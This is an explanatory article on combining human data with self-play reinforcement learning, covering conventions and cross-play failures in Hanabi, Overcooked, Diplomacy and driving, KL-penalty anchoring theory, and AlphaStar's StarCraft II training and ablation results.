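# Human data in self-play training: StarCraft II, Overcooked, Hanabi and driving

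## Why agents trained with copies of themselves can fail with people

Self-play trains a computer program by having it play against, or alongside, copies of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in a simulated game or street and receives a numerical reward (say +1 for a win and −1 for a loss). Over many rounds it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. The result is a policy, usually a neural network, which gives the probability of each available action in every situation.

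An agent learning a multiplayer game needs other players to practise with. People are slow and expensive, and a fixed practice program soon becomes too easy. If the agent plays against a copy of itself, its opponent improves as fast as it does, and it can go from random moves to expert play without any human games. The laboratory DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero this way in 2017. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol.

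An agent trained with copies of itself can fail when it has to share a task with a person. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) give the example of a simulated car rewarded only for reaching its destination safely. It may learn to drive there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. The other cars run the same policy and have adjusted to it, so the reward doesn't penalize the habit.

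### Two small games

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) use two small game trees to explain why this did not stop self-play from working in Go. In each tree, the agent goes left or right, then a human goes left or right, and the two moves together determine the payoff.

One tree is a zero-sum game, where whatever the agent gains the human loses. The agent plans for the worst case and goes right, because even if a competent human answers by going left and limits it to 3, that is more than it could guarantee by going left. The human instead goes right by mistake, so the agent predicted the wrong move but gets 7, four points more than it planned for.

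In the other tree, both players receive the same payoff. The best outcome, 8, is on the left branch, so the agent goes left and relies on the human to make the move that reaches it. The human mistakenly goes left too, and both get 1. This is the lowest payoff in the tree, so they could not have done worse if the agent had gone right.

A player is guaranteed at least 3 in the competitive game but can only hope for 8 in the shared game. Self-play, if it converges, converges to an equilibrium, a set of policies such that no player could do better by changing theirs alone. In two-player zero-sum games, every equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum score, as Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) point out in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, so it hardly matters which equilibrium the training finds. In practice, training stops somewhat short of an equilibrium.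 In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) built an agent that beat top human players at a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy but lost about nine games in ten to an opponent trained specifically to exploit it. Against people, though, self-play has worked very well in such games. When players share a payoff, an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees a minimum score.

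### Conventions

A joint plan can fail even when nobody makes a mistake. If a British driver and a French driver approach each other and each keeps to the side they learned at home, they will collide. If both drivers get a payoff of 1 for keeping to the same side and 0 otherwise, "everyone keeps left" and "everyone keeps right" are both equilibria. Each is a convention, one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it works only if the partner follows it too. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis of conventions in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarizes his view of a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. A convention perpetuates itself because nobody gains by departing from it alone.

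An agent trained only by self-play can't learn which side of the road the locals drive on. Both sides earn the same reward, and chance events early in training determine which one a run settles on. Lerer and Peysakhovich observed this in a simulated town where ten drivers earned +1 for each destination they reached and −5 for each collision with another driver. Across 20 training runs, some groups settled on the left and others on the right. Drivers did well among those they had trained with and worse among nine drivers from a run that had settled on the other side. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) describe a simpler case in which robots that learn by self-play to swerve left or right will crash half the time when they meet robots from separate runs.

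There can be far more than two equally good conventions. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a speaker to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, using any of 20 meaningless symbols. Assigning a different symbol to each landmark gives 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 equally good codes, and a speaker and a listener from different runs could not communicate. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) similarly remark in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that an agent that invented its own language in self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

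Self-play also favors some conventions over others. In a small game with four conventions, *ConventionPlay* (2026) reports that self-play produced mostly agents that followed the easy-to-find ones, and only a few that followed the hardest. Sometimes the neglected convention is the better one. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested a hunting game in which a player can pick plants alone for 1 point each, or step onto a stag together with the partner for 5 points each. A player who steps onto the stag alone earns nothing, and early in training the partner is seldom there, so hunting seems unrewarding. No pair trained by ordinary self-play learned to hunt together.

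### Scores with copies and scores with others

An agent's self-play score is its score when paired with a copy of itself, and its cross-play score is its score with a partner it did not train with. A low self-play score means the agent has not learned the task or has settled on a poor way of doing it, and better training may well fix that. An agent that scores high in self-play but low with people has learned the task in a way that depends on partners behaving like its copies, and more self-play does not penalize that dependence.

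Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate this problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull a lever and are rewarded only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores a perfect 1 with a copy of itself. Two agents from separate training runs match only about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Strangers who haven't agreed on labels can't tell the nine levers apart, so they could only single out the 0.9 lever, which self-play never chooses when it aims for the highest team reward.

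The same gap appears in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and must share information through a limited supply of hints. The maximum score is 25. Hu and colleagues trained agents that averaged 23.97 with themselves but 2.52 with separately trained agents of the same type. In one bad pairing, an agent used a hint about a colour to mean "discard the first card", but its partner took it to mean "play the second". When 20 members of a board game club played with a leading self-play agent, they averaged 9.15. That agent had scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random seed used in training. A high score with similarly trained agents is therefore weak evidence that an agent will play well with people.

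Some of the drop would occur with any agent, because people make mistakes that no partner can repair. To account for this in their version of the cooking game Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent with the same simulated human they used as the test partner. The self-play agents performed well below that agent.

### The Diplomacy precedent

Experiments with the board game Diplomacy tested how much human data can help with these failures. In the full game, seven players give orders to their armies simultaneously on a map of Europe, and they can rarely advance without a rival's help. In the "no-press" version, they may not talk. In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA for this version entirely by self-play. One DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games, scored 11.0%, where an equal share is 14.3%. One SearchBot playing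 against six DORAs scored 1.1%. DORAs from two separate training runs also did badly when they played each other, scoring roughly 3% and 8%. The following year, Bakhtin and colleagues added a penalty for departing from human play. In 200 games with 62 human participants, the two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, averaged 27% and 26%, while DORA averaged 13%. With standard errors of three to four points, the order of the top agents is uncertain, but chance is a less likely explanation for DORA's much lower score.

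### Three uses of human data

Researchers usually begin with behaviour cloning, a form of supervised learning in which they train a policy network on recordings of people to predict the action a person would choose in each situation. A cloned policy is rarely good enough by itself. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) note that cloned policies play much worse than the experts they copy in games that demand planning. Small errors also lead a cloned policy into situations that the recordings never covered.

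A small amount of human data can show an agent which convention to follow, while self-play teaches it the skills it needs. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's simulated town, 20 observed actions, two from each driver, were enough for an agent trained by self-play to learn which side of the road the other drivers used. Those 20 actions were far too few to train a competent driver by imitation alone.

The simplest way to combine human data with self-play is seeding, which starts reinforcement learning from the parameters of a policy trained on human play instead of from random ones. The agent then starts out favoring sensible moves, which matters when there are too many moves to try them all. Bakhtin and colleagues show a Diplomacy position in which only two of Austria's possible actions dislodge a crucial French unit, and random sampling would find one of them about once in a million tries. But seeding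 only sets the starting point, and when Bakhtin and colleagues let self-play run freely on a seeded Diplomacy agent, its moves drifted away from human ones as training went on.

A penalty for departing from human play continually pushes an agent back toward it. The designers freeze the cloned policy as an anchor policy. During training, or while the agent looks ahead for a move, they subtract from its reward an amount that grows with the distance between its choices and the anchor's. The anchor weight, λ, sets how heavily that distance is penalized. Diplodocus and the driving agents of Cornelisse and colleagues both use this kind of penalty.

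The cloned policy can also serve as the agent's training partner. An agent trained to score as well as possible with this partner is a best response to a human model. It does not need to act like a person itself, and it may learn to rely on errors that the model makes but people do not. The Diplomacy tournament included an agent of this type, which averaged 23%, too close to Diplodocus's score for the tournament alone to show which was better.

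### Strength cost and novelty cost

People are not perfect players, so an agent penalized for every departure from their habits may pass over a better move. To measure how much performance is lost by staying close to human play, researchers need to train the system once with the human data and once without it, using the same network, reward and amount of practice, and then give both agents the same test. Cornelisse and colleagues did this for driving. Jacob and colleagues' comparison with the cloned policy in chess and Go instead measures how much looking ahead adds to imitation.

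The choice of test also matters. In a two-player zero-sum game, the two agents can play each other, but in a game full of conventions, the result depends on who the other players are. Bakhtin and colleagues trained one Diplomacy agent that kept drawing its candidate moves from a human-trained policy. Among six SearchBots it scored 36.3%, more than three times DORA's result, but among six DORAs it scored 3.2%. It therefore makes little sense to ask which of the two is stronger without specifying the other players. In fully cooperative games, the self-play score is the natural measure of strength, and the score with people shows what the human data contributed. The data can even increase strength, as in the stag game, where observations of players who hunted led agents to a higher payoff than ordinary self-play reached.

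Staying close to human play can also make an agent lose novelty, meaning that it fails to find or use effective strategies that are unknown or rare among people. Win rates don't measure this loss, because two agents can win equally often while only one does anything an expert would find new. Measuring it requires collecting the strategies that the unconstrained agent uses and human records rarely contain, checking that they work, and counting how often the human-anchored agent uses them. The check is essential because a strategy can easily be unusual without being effective. For example, a private code for Hanabi hints is rare among people but worthless with anyone who does not share it.

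### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical argument can show which policy a given use of human data favours under ideal training. Comparing training runs with and without human data, such as those for StarCraft II, can show how the data affects an agent's strength and range of strategies. Recorded games and traffic can show how closely an agent's choices match people's, but the people in a recording cannot react to the agent. Tests with a human proxy, a program trained on human play, can show how an agent copes with a partner that reacts, but they are informative about people only to the extent that the proxy resembles them. Experiments with live players can measure directly how well an agent works with people, at least with the few dozen or few hundred who take part.

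## Theory: how human data changes what an agent learns

To penalize an agent for departing from human play, designers need a measure of the departure. Most of them use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Let π(a) be the probability that the agent takes action a in a given situation, and τ(a) the probability that the anchor policy takes it. The divergence of the agent from the anchor is then

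KL(π || τ) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a) / τ(a)),

where the sum runs over all available actions. The logarithm measures how much likelier the agent is than the anchor to take an action, and the formula averages these logarithms over the agent's own choices. The result is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. If people choose option A 90% of the time and option B 10% of the time, an agent that always chooses A has a divergence of ln(1/0.9), or 0.11. One that always chooses B has a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30.

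### The policy that the penalty favors

Let Q(a) be the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a now. Jacob and colleagues give each player in their Diplomacy search the goal of maximizing

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π || τ).

A short calculation finds the best policy. Define a candidate

π*(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) over all actions and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q(a) = λ · ln(π*(a)/τ(a)) + λ · ln Z. If this expression replaces Q(a) in the goal, the terms in τ cancel and leave

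λ · ln Z − λ · KL(π || π*).

The agent cannot affect the first term. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula to choose moves in Hanabi.

With only two actions, Z drops out and the formula becomes a statement about odds:

π(A)/π(B) = τ(A)/τ(B) × exp((Q(A) − Q(B))/λ).

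The agent's odds of choosing action A over action B are the human odds multiplied by e (about 2.72) for every λ points of reward by which A is better. The anchor weight λ is therefore measured in units of reward, so doubling every payoff in a game without changing λ has the same effect as halving λ.

As λ shrinks towards zero, the agent puts all its probability on the action with the highest expected reward. If several actions tie for best, it divides its choices among them in human proportions, so even a tiny penalty can determine how it chooses between equally good actions. As λ grows, the exponential factor approaches 1 and the agent becomes a copy of the anchor, mistakes included. At every setting in between, the agent never takes an action that the anchor never takes. If the anchor picks all actions equally often, it carries no information about people, and the formula describes a player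 who makes serious errors less often than minor ones. Game theorists call an equilibrium among such players a quantal response equilibrium.

Under this formula, an action that people take once in 1,000 cases must earn λ · ln(999), or about 6.9λ, more reward than the one they take the other 999 times to become equally likely. The same reasoning limits how much reward the agent can lose by staying close to human play. Always playing the best action, a*, would incur a penalty of λ · ln(1/τ(a*)). Since π* does at least as well after penalties, its reward can be lower than that of a* by at most this amount. If people choose the best action half the time, the agent loses at most 0.69λ. If they choose it once in 1,000 cases, the agent could lose up to 6.9λ.

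Designers usually choose the weight λ by trying several values. They can also set a target divergence and let λ adjust to meet it. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, from a course on training language models with human feedback, describes a controller that raises λ when the measured divergence is above the target and lowers λ when it is below.

### Two conventions

In self-play, the value of an action, Q(a), depends on the partner, which is a copy of the agent and changes along with it. Q(a) therefore can't be treated as given, as it has been so far.

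Consider two players who each choose A or B at the same moment. If both choose A, each gets 8. If both choose B, each gets 10. A mismatch pays nothing. People choose A 90% of the time, so the human odds are 9 to 1. If the partner chooses A with probability x, A is worth 8x and B is worth 10(1 − x), and the agent's new odds of choosing A are

9 × exp((18x − 10)/λ).

Both players then adopt the new policy, which changes x, and the calculation starts again.

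Suppose both copies start by always choosing B, as they might after ordinary self-play. At λ = 1.5, the odds of choosing A after the first round are 9 × exp(−6.67), or 0.011, so each player chooses A 1.1% of the time. That slightly raises the value of A, and after a few more rounds the rate settles at 1.3%, so the human habit has little effect on how the copies play.

At λ = 2, the players reach 5.7% after the first round, then 9.2%, 12.2%, 15.4%, 19.5%, 25.9%, 38.5%, 66.0% and 95.8% in the following rounds, and they settle at 99.8%. Each small move towards A makes A more valuable to the partner, and this time the process doesn't stall.

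| Anchor weight λ | Agent chooses A | Average payoff with a copy | Average payoff with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.3% | 9.74 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 7.97 | 7.19 |
| Very large | 90% | 6.58 | 6.58 |

An agent that moves to the human convention loses about 2 points in 10 when paired with a copy of itself and gains about 6 when paired with a person. The move happens abruptly as the anchor's weight increases. Up to a weight of about 1.87, the process has a stable resting point near each convention, and the starting point determines which one it reaches. Above 1.87, the resting point near B disappears, leaving only the one near the human convention. A designer who tried weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 from this start might conclude that the anchor has no effect.

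Too much weight also lowers the score. An exact copy of human play scores 6.58 with a person, less than the agent at λ = 2, because it reproduces people's inconsistency as well as their preference for A.

General theorems give looser bounds than this calculation. Jacob and colleagues prove that, in any game, the average policy of their search algorithm eventually diverges from the anchor by at most D/λ, where D is an upper bound on the player's reward. Here D is 10, and always choosing B has a divergence of 2.30. The theorem therefore rules out an agent that always chooses B only when λ exceeds about 4.3, more than twice the weight at which B collapses.

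### Training against a model of a person

The penalty in this example corrects a problem caused by self-play. If the agent instead trains with a fixed partner who chooses A 90% of the time, whatever the agent does, then choosing A earns 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 on average and choosing B earns 0.1 × 10 = 1. A is the best response, and the agent will find it without a penalty.

The argument for training a best response to a human model is that a partner whose policy never changes is, for the agent, part of the environment, like the dice in a board game. There is then no equilibrium to select, and ordinary reinforcement learning can search for the policy with the highest reward. If the model is exact, that policy is by definition the best one for playing with people, and adding a penalty to training could not improve its score.

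Small errors in the model are tolerable when the agent makes a single decision. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 10, and the model misjudges the probability of any set of human replies by at most one percentage point. The estimated value of each action is then off by at most 0.1, so the action that looks best is at most 0.2 worse than the best action.

Errors in a model of human play matter more in longer games, because the agent's moves determine which situations come up. A cloned policy predicts people well in common situations but may be very wrong in rare ones. Reinforcement learning tries many actions and keeps whatever scores well, so it tends to find the rare situations in which the model is more helpful than a person would be. Hu and colleagues object to plain best responses for this reason. An agent may discover odd actions that make its simulated partner play slightly better but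 don't help people. It may also develop new conventions to which the model's replies are essentially arbitrary. Human partners could then become confused, abandon their usual play, or quit because the agent seems to make no sense. Hu and colleagues add that because cloned policies are weak, the agent may never learn how to respond to a strong partner.

Their remedy is to put a penalty back into best-response training. When the agent evaluates its next move, it picks the action with the highest Q(a) + λ · ln τ(a), where τ is the cloned policy. This is the earlier penalty for an agent that always commits to one action, since such an agent's divergence from τ is −ln τ(a).

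The penalty weight λ can be much smaller here than in self-play. Suppose the two-convention game also had a strange gesture that people make once in 1,000 games. The recordings contain few human replies to it, and the model's replies happen to earn 7.65 points on average, against 7.2 for choosing A. A plain best response therefore learns the gesture, which baffles real people. The penalty lowers the gesture's value relative to A by λ · ln(0.9/0.001), or 6.8λ, so any weight above 0.07 restores A. Hu and colleagues also note that λ can be small in this step, where it mostly settles choices between actions of nearly equal value.

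A small penalty does not help when people adapt. Someone who plays repeatedly with an agent that always chooses B might switch to B, and both would then earn 10. A model fixed at 90% A can't represent that change, so an agent trained against it has no reason to try B. The best response to the model would therefore lose both strength and novelty, even though the model described people's initial behaviour perfectly.

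### The two orders of KL divergence

Swapping the two policies in the KL formula gives a different number. For example, people in a given situation might almost always choose the same one of two actions, so that τ = (0.999, 0.001), while an agent chooses each equally often, so that π = (0.5, 0.5).

KL(π || τ) averages over the agent's choices. Half of these are an unusual action that the agent takes 500 times as often as people do, which contributes 0.5 × ln(500), or 3.11. The familiar action subtracts 0.35, for a total of 2.76. KL(τ || π) averages over people's choices, and 99.9% of these are the familiar action, which the agent takes half as often as people do. The familiar action contributes about ln(2) and the unusual action almost nothing, so the total is 0.69. KL(π || τ) therefore penalizes new actions far more heavily than KL(τ || π), which mainly penalizes an agent for dropping human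 ones.

The two penalties also lead to different policies. Under the second, setting the derivative of the goal to zero gives

π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (μ − Q(a)),

where the constant μ exceeds every Q(a) and makes the probabilities add up to one. The table shows how often an agent takes the new action in the same situation, depending on how much better that action is than the familiar one.

| Advantage of the new action | Use of the new action, averaging over the agent's choices: KL(π, τ) | Use of the new action, averaging over people's choices: KL(τ, π) |
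|---|---|---|
| 2λ | 0.7% | 50% |
| 5λ | 13% | 80% |
| 10λ | 96% | 90% |
| 20λ | Over 99.99% | 95% |

When the discovery has an advantage of 5λ, the first agent mostly uses it and the second mostly ignores it. At 20λ, the first agent almost never takes the human action, while the second still takes it one time in twenty. A designer who wants new strategies to emerge while human ones stay available would have reason to prefer KL(τ || π).

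Jacob and colleagues use KL(π || τ) in Diplomacy, as does the later Diplomacy agent Diplodocus. The Hanabi formula of Hu and colleagues corresponds to the same order. The tree search Jacob and colleagues use in chess and Go implicitly follows the opposite order, KL(τ || π). Cornelisse and colleagues also use this opposite order for their driving agents, and calculate the penalty in situations the agent reaches during self-play rather than in recorded ones.

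Judging by the paper's wording alone, either of the two columns above could apply to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the penalty as the KL divergence "between the supervised and current policy", which doesn't specify the order. The details of the algorithm are in separate pseudocode.

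Jacob and colleagues chose their order in Diplomacy because it made the mathematics and programming easier, and they did not find the exact form of the penalty critical. They based that judgment on agents that search for a move during play and are designed to play strongly and in a human-like way. It is weaker evidence about long training runs, where an agent may never practice a rarely tried action enough to make it useful.

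### Selecting an equilibrium with a few observations

Recorded choices can also guide self-play without a separate anchor policy. In observationally augmented self-play, Lerer and Peysakhovich train each agent both to earn reward in games with the other learning agents and to give high probability to a small set of recorded actions. The second goal is behaviour cloning with a weight λ. In the recorded situations, it has the same effect as a penalty on KL(τ || π), where τ is the recorded players' policy, because the two quantities differ only by an amount that the agent can't change. In all other situations, the agent has to learn what to do through self-play.

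A few observations can be enough because the method assumes that the people in the recordings already play some equilibrium. Twenty actions are too few to identify one way of driving among all possible ones, but they can show whether people keep left or right if those are the only two sensible candidates. In principle, one could list every equilibrium of the game and pick the one that makes the recorded actions most probable. Complex games have too many equilibria to list, so the method uses self-play to search for one and uses the recordings to bias the search toward equilibria that match them.

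Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that this can work for a simplified learning process in which two players take turns switching to the best response to each other. Every equilibrium has a basin of attraction, the set of starting policies from which the process reaches that equilibrium. The players start with random policies, except that the designers replace their actions in the recorded situations with the recorded actions. The theorem requires that when one player moves closer to a convention, the other's best response does not move further from it. Driving on one side of the road plausibly has this property.

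The first part of the proof shows that if a starting policy already leads to the recorded convention, it still does after some of its actions are replaced with the convention's. The second part starts with a policy that leads elsewhere and replaces its actions with the convention's, one situation at a time. Once every action has been replaced, the policy is the convention itself, so one of the replacements must have moved it into the basin, the set of starting policies that lead to the convention. An observation of that situation therefore makes the basin larger. Other observations may add nothing, and a larger basin still need not contain every starting policy.

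Overwriting actions throughout training, instead of only at the start, can create equilibria that the real game lacks. Lerer and Peysakhovich give an example with five players who each choose A or B and earn a point for every other player who made the same choice. Normally they all settle on A or all on B. If one player must always play A, the other four can settle on B, and none of the four gains by switching. Letting the weight λ fade to zero during training avoids these extra equilibria in theory, though a constant weight of 1 caused no visible problems in their experiments.

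In the language game, the speaker only has to match three landmarks with three symbols, and behaviour cloning alone was enough to teach it the existing code. The listener has to understand the symbol and then travel to the landmark. Cloning failed badly at this task, while the combined method succeeded with relatively few observations. In the stag hunt, ordinary training produced no hunters to record, so Lerer and Peysakhovich created some by changing the rewards. They made plants worthless and gave an agent 0.1 for stepping on the stag alone.

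In all three games, the recorded players were trained agents, in most cases ones that had settled into a convention with each other. That makes the equilibrium assumption fairly safe. It is less safe for people, who are less consistent. In the two-convention game, suppose someone records nine choices of A and one of B. The equilibria "always A" and "always B" both give this record a probability of zero. Picking the equilibrium that best fits the data would therefore select the only other one, in which each player chooses A five times in nine, so that the other gains nothing by preferring either option. Its average payoff is 4.44, whether the partner is a copy or a person. The method that Lerer and Peysakhovich actually use is more tolerant, since it only rewards agreement with the recordings and can treat the single B as a mistake.

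### What seeding leaves open

The basin argument also applies to seeding self-play with a model trained on recorded actions. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020), a follow-up to Lerer and Peysakhovich's work, concludes that seeding can at best make the desired convention more likely, not guarantee it.

In the two-convention game, seeding works if the cloned policy is accurate. If two copies start by choosing A 90% of the time, A is worth 7.2 points on average and B is worth 1, so self-play leads them to A without any penalty. This happens as long as the copies start by choosing A more than five times in nine, or about 56% of the time. If too few recordings or a poor network produce a clone that chooses A only half the time, A is worth 4 and B is worth 5. Self-play then moves to B, and the finished agent earns an average of 1 point with real people.

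An agent can also start close to human play and move away from it during training, as the seeded Diplomacy agent of Bakhtin and colleagues did. Jacob and colleagues tested how well Diplomacy agents predict people's orders. DORA predicted 29.1% correctly, and an agent that started from a human-trained policy predicted 37.8%, which is still poor by their standards. Their own search with a penalty weight of 0.1 predicted people about as well as the cloned policy did. They also describe an earlier project in which cooperation between Diplomacy agents broke down when reinforcement learning continued from a cloned policy.

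A small StarCraft II project suggests the same thing. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) compares three ways of combining human replays with reinforcement learning, and the agent trained without a KL penalty developed the most unusual strategy. The paper says this was "presumably" because the penalty was missing, but with only three agents, the difference could be due to chance.

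### Two-player zero-sum games

An agent that plays an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game avoids these dangers, because no opponent can push its average score below the equilibrium value. If a human could, the agent's equilibrium opponent would gain by switching to the human's policy, so the original pair of policies would not have been an equilibrium. An agent that plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, at random, breaks even on average against everyone, including people whose conventions it has never seen.

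An anchor can't improve that guarantee and may weaken it. Jacob and colleagues prove that, in a two-player zero-sum game, their penalized players end up close to an equilibrium of the original game, with an error of at most λ times a constant. Giving the anchor more weight may therefore make the agent easier to exploit.

Human data can still be useful there. If people play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an agent that knows this can always play paper and win 0.25 points per game on average, while the equilibrium policy averages zero. The risk is that an opponent who notices can play scissors every time. Human-like play can also be a goal in itself, for instance in a program that people want to learn from.

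In StarCraft II, the main reason to anchor an agent to human play is that self-play has trouble finding good strategies. A player gathers resources, constructs buildings and commands an army in real time, and AlphaStar has roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. Vinyals and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Building aircraft would help only if the agent could also use them well, which takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. Clumsy first attempts lose games, so reinforcement learning discourages them. AlphaStar therefore starts from a policy trained on human games and is penalized for departing from it, which preserves a range of human strategies during training.

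Self-play can also miss the equilibrium by cycling through strategies, where one beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. An agent caught in such a cycle may be unable to counter an opening that any experienced player would try. Vinyals and colleagues give robustness against likely human play as another reason to use human data.

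## Training runs in StarCraft II with and without human data

StarCraft II is a computer strategy game from Blizzard Entertainment that professionals play for prize money. In a standard match, two players each choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, and start with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which players spend on buildings, fighting units and better technology. Players see only what is near their own units, so they must scout to learn what the opponent is building. A match lasts about ten minutes, and a player who loses every building loses.

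In StarCraft II, one player's win is the other's loss, so AlphaStar can beat people without sharing their conventions. DeepMind used human games mainly to help AlphaStar find good strategies during training.

### The exploration problem

Strong armies in StarCraft II take many steps to build. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a Zerg player whose opponent is producing Mutalisks, which fly. Hydralisks are a good counter, but to get them the player must upgrade the main building to a Lair, add a Hydralisk Den and then train the units, while workers gather enough resources for each purchase.

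A person can read the necessary steps in the game's instructions and confirm them in a few matches. An agent that starts with random moves has to find the whole sequence by chance. If it had a 1 in 100 chance of taking each of five necessary steps in time, it would complete the sequence in one game out of 10 billion on average. These numbers are invented, but the real odds also shrink with every added step.

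The agent learns little from a single lucky success, because the reward for winning comes only at the end of the game and the crucial upgrade was one action among thousands. Clumsy first attempts at the upgrade also tend to lose games, as with the aircraft described earlier, so trial and error pushes the agent towards early attacks that need few resources. Han and colleagues found that, without extra help, even agents that had started from human play needed a lot of training to learn that Hydralisks require a Lair.

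### How DeepMind trained AlphaStar

Vinyals and colleagues started with 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of Blizzard's rankings. For each race, they trained a network by behaviour cloning to predict the player's next action. They then trained it on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200, close to the rating of the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who worked with the team. In Protoss-versus-Protoss games against Elite, the strongest built-in bot that plays by the normal rules, this second step raised the network's win rate from 87% to 96%.

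People play StarCraft II in many different ways, and the network had to learn all of them. It therefore received an extra input, z, that summarizes the player's strategy in one recorded game. This summary lists the first 20 buildings and units the player made and which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. By learning to predict the player's actions with z as an input, the network learned to carry out a given strategy. In a tenth of the training examples, z was blank so that the network could also play without a given strategy.

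DeepMind seeded reinforcement learning with this supervised policy and kept the policy as the anchor for a KL penalty throughout training.

z applies to the plan for a whole game, rather than to single actions as the penalty does. During training, the main agents received z statistics drawn at random from human games and additional "pseudo-rewards" for following them. For the opening, the pseudo-reward depended on the edit distance between the human's and the agent's lists of purchases, which is the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. For the rest of the game, it depended on the Hamming distance, the number of entries in which the two records differ. Each type of pseudo-reward was active a quarter of the time.

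If the player in the human game that z comes from builds aircraft early, the agent earns some reward for building aircraft, even while it still handles them badly and loses. It therefore gets practice with aircraft that the reward for winning alone would have discouraged.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league of past and present agents to keep it from cycling through strategies. Three main agents, one for each race, learned to beat all the other agents. They played 35% of their games against each other's current versions, 50% against past members of the league, and 15% against past opponents that they could no longer beat or that had found weaknesses in them.

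The league chose past opponents with weight (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's win rate against the opponent and p sets how strongly hard opponents are favoured. With p = 2, an opponent the agent beats half the time is chosen 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. An opponent it always beats is never chosen.

The other nine agents were exploiters. Main exploiters trained against the main agents to find their weaknesses, and league exploiters trained to find strategies that no agent in the league could beat. Whenever an exploiter won more than 70% of its games against its targets, or reached its time limit, the league stored a frozen copy of it as a future opponent. The league then reset main exploiters to the supervised policy every time, and league exploiters with a probability of 25%. Han and colleagues calculate that main exploiters were reset about once a day and league exploiters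 about every two days. The main agents were never reset, but throughout the 44 days of training they kept playing opponents that had recently started from a policy trained on human play.

The league eventually contained almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues looked for rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million that involved an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Later main agents consistently beat earlier ones, so the main agents were mostly improving rather than cycling.

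### Removing the human data

Vinyals and colleagues ran an ablation, a set of experiments that leave out parts of a system, to find out what the human data contributed. The setup was smaller than the full league and had no exploiters. All games were Protoss against Protoss on one map, Kairos Junction. Main agents split their games equally between self-play and past opponents, and training stopped after 10 billion steps.

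The table gives each version's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. From the third row on, each version adds one use of human data to the version above it. In the rating model of Vinyals and colleagues, the stronger player's chance of winning is about Φ(gap/400), where gap is the difference between the two players' ratings and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column applies this formula.

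| Use of human data | Elo rating | Predicted win rate against the version above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 149 | |
| Supervised learning only, no reinforcement learning | 936 | 97.5% |
| Reinforcement learning seeded with the supervised policy | 1,020 | 58% |
| KL penalty added | 1,400 | 83% |
| Strategy statistic z added | 1,540 | 64% |

The usual chess formula would give 99%, 62%, 90% and 69%. Either way, these are predictions, not the results of direct matches, and they can be quite inaccurate. For example, the formula gives the supervised agent an 80% chance against the Elite bot, which is rated 603, but the supervised Protoss agents won 87% and 96% of their games against it.

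On this scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0, and the built-in Very Easy bot is rated 418. After 10 billion steps of self-play, the agent without human data would beat the Very Easy bot in only about one game in four. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* says that the Very Easy bot avoids building large armies and that a person without much experience can defeat it.

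Seeding solved much of this problem, but the seeded agent was only 84 points stronger than the supervised policy it started from. With the KL penalty, the same amount of training added 464 points. At least over this period, the agent needed the penalty throughout training to benefit much from reinforcement learning.

Other parts of the system had smaller effects. With all the human data, an agent trained by self-play alone reached a rating of 1,519, only 21 points below the version that also played past opponents. But it forgot more of what it had learned, and its lowest win rate against any of its past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the version with mixed opponents. Adding main exploiters to the league raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

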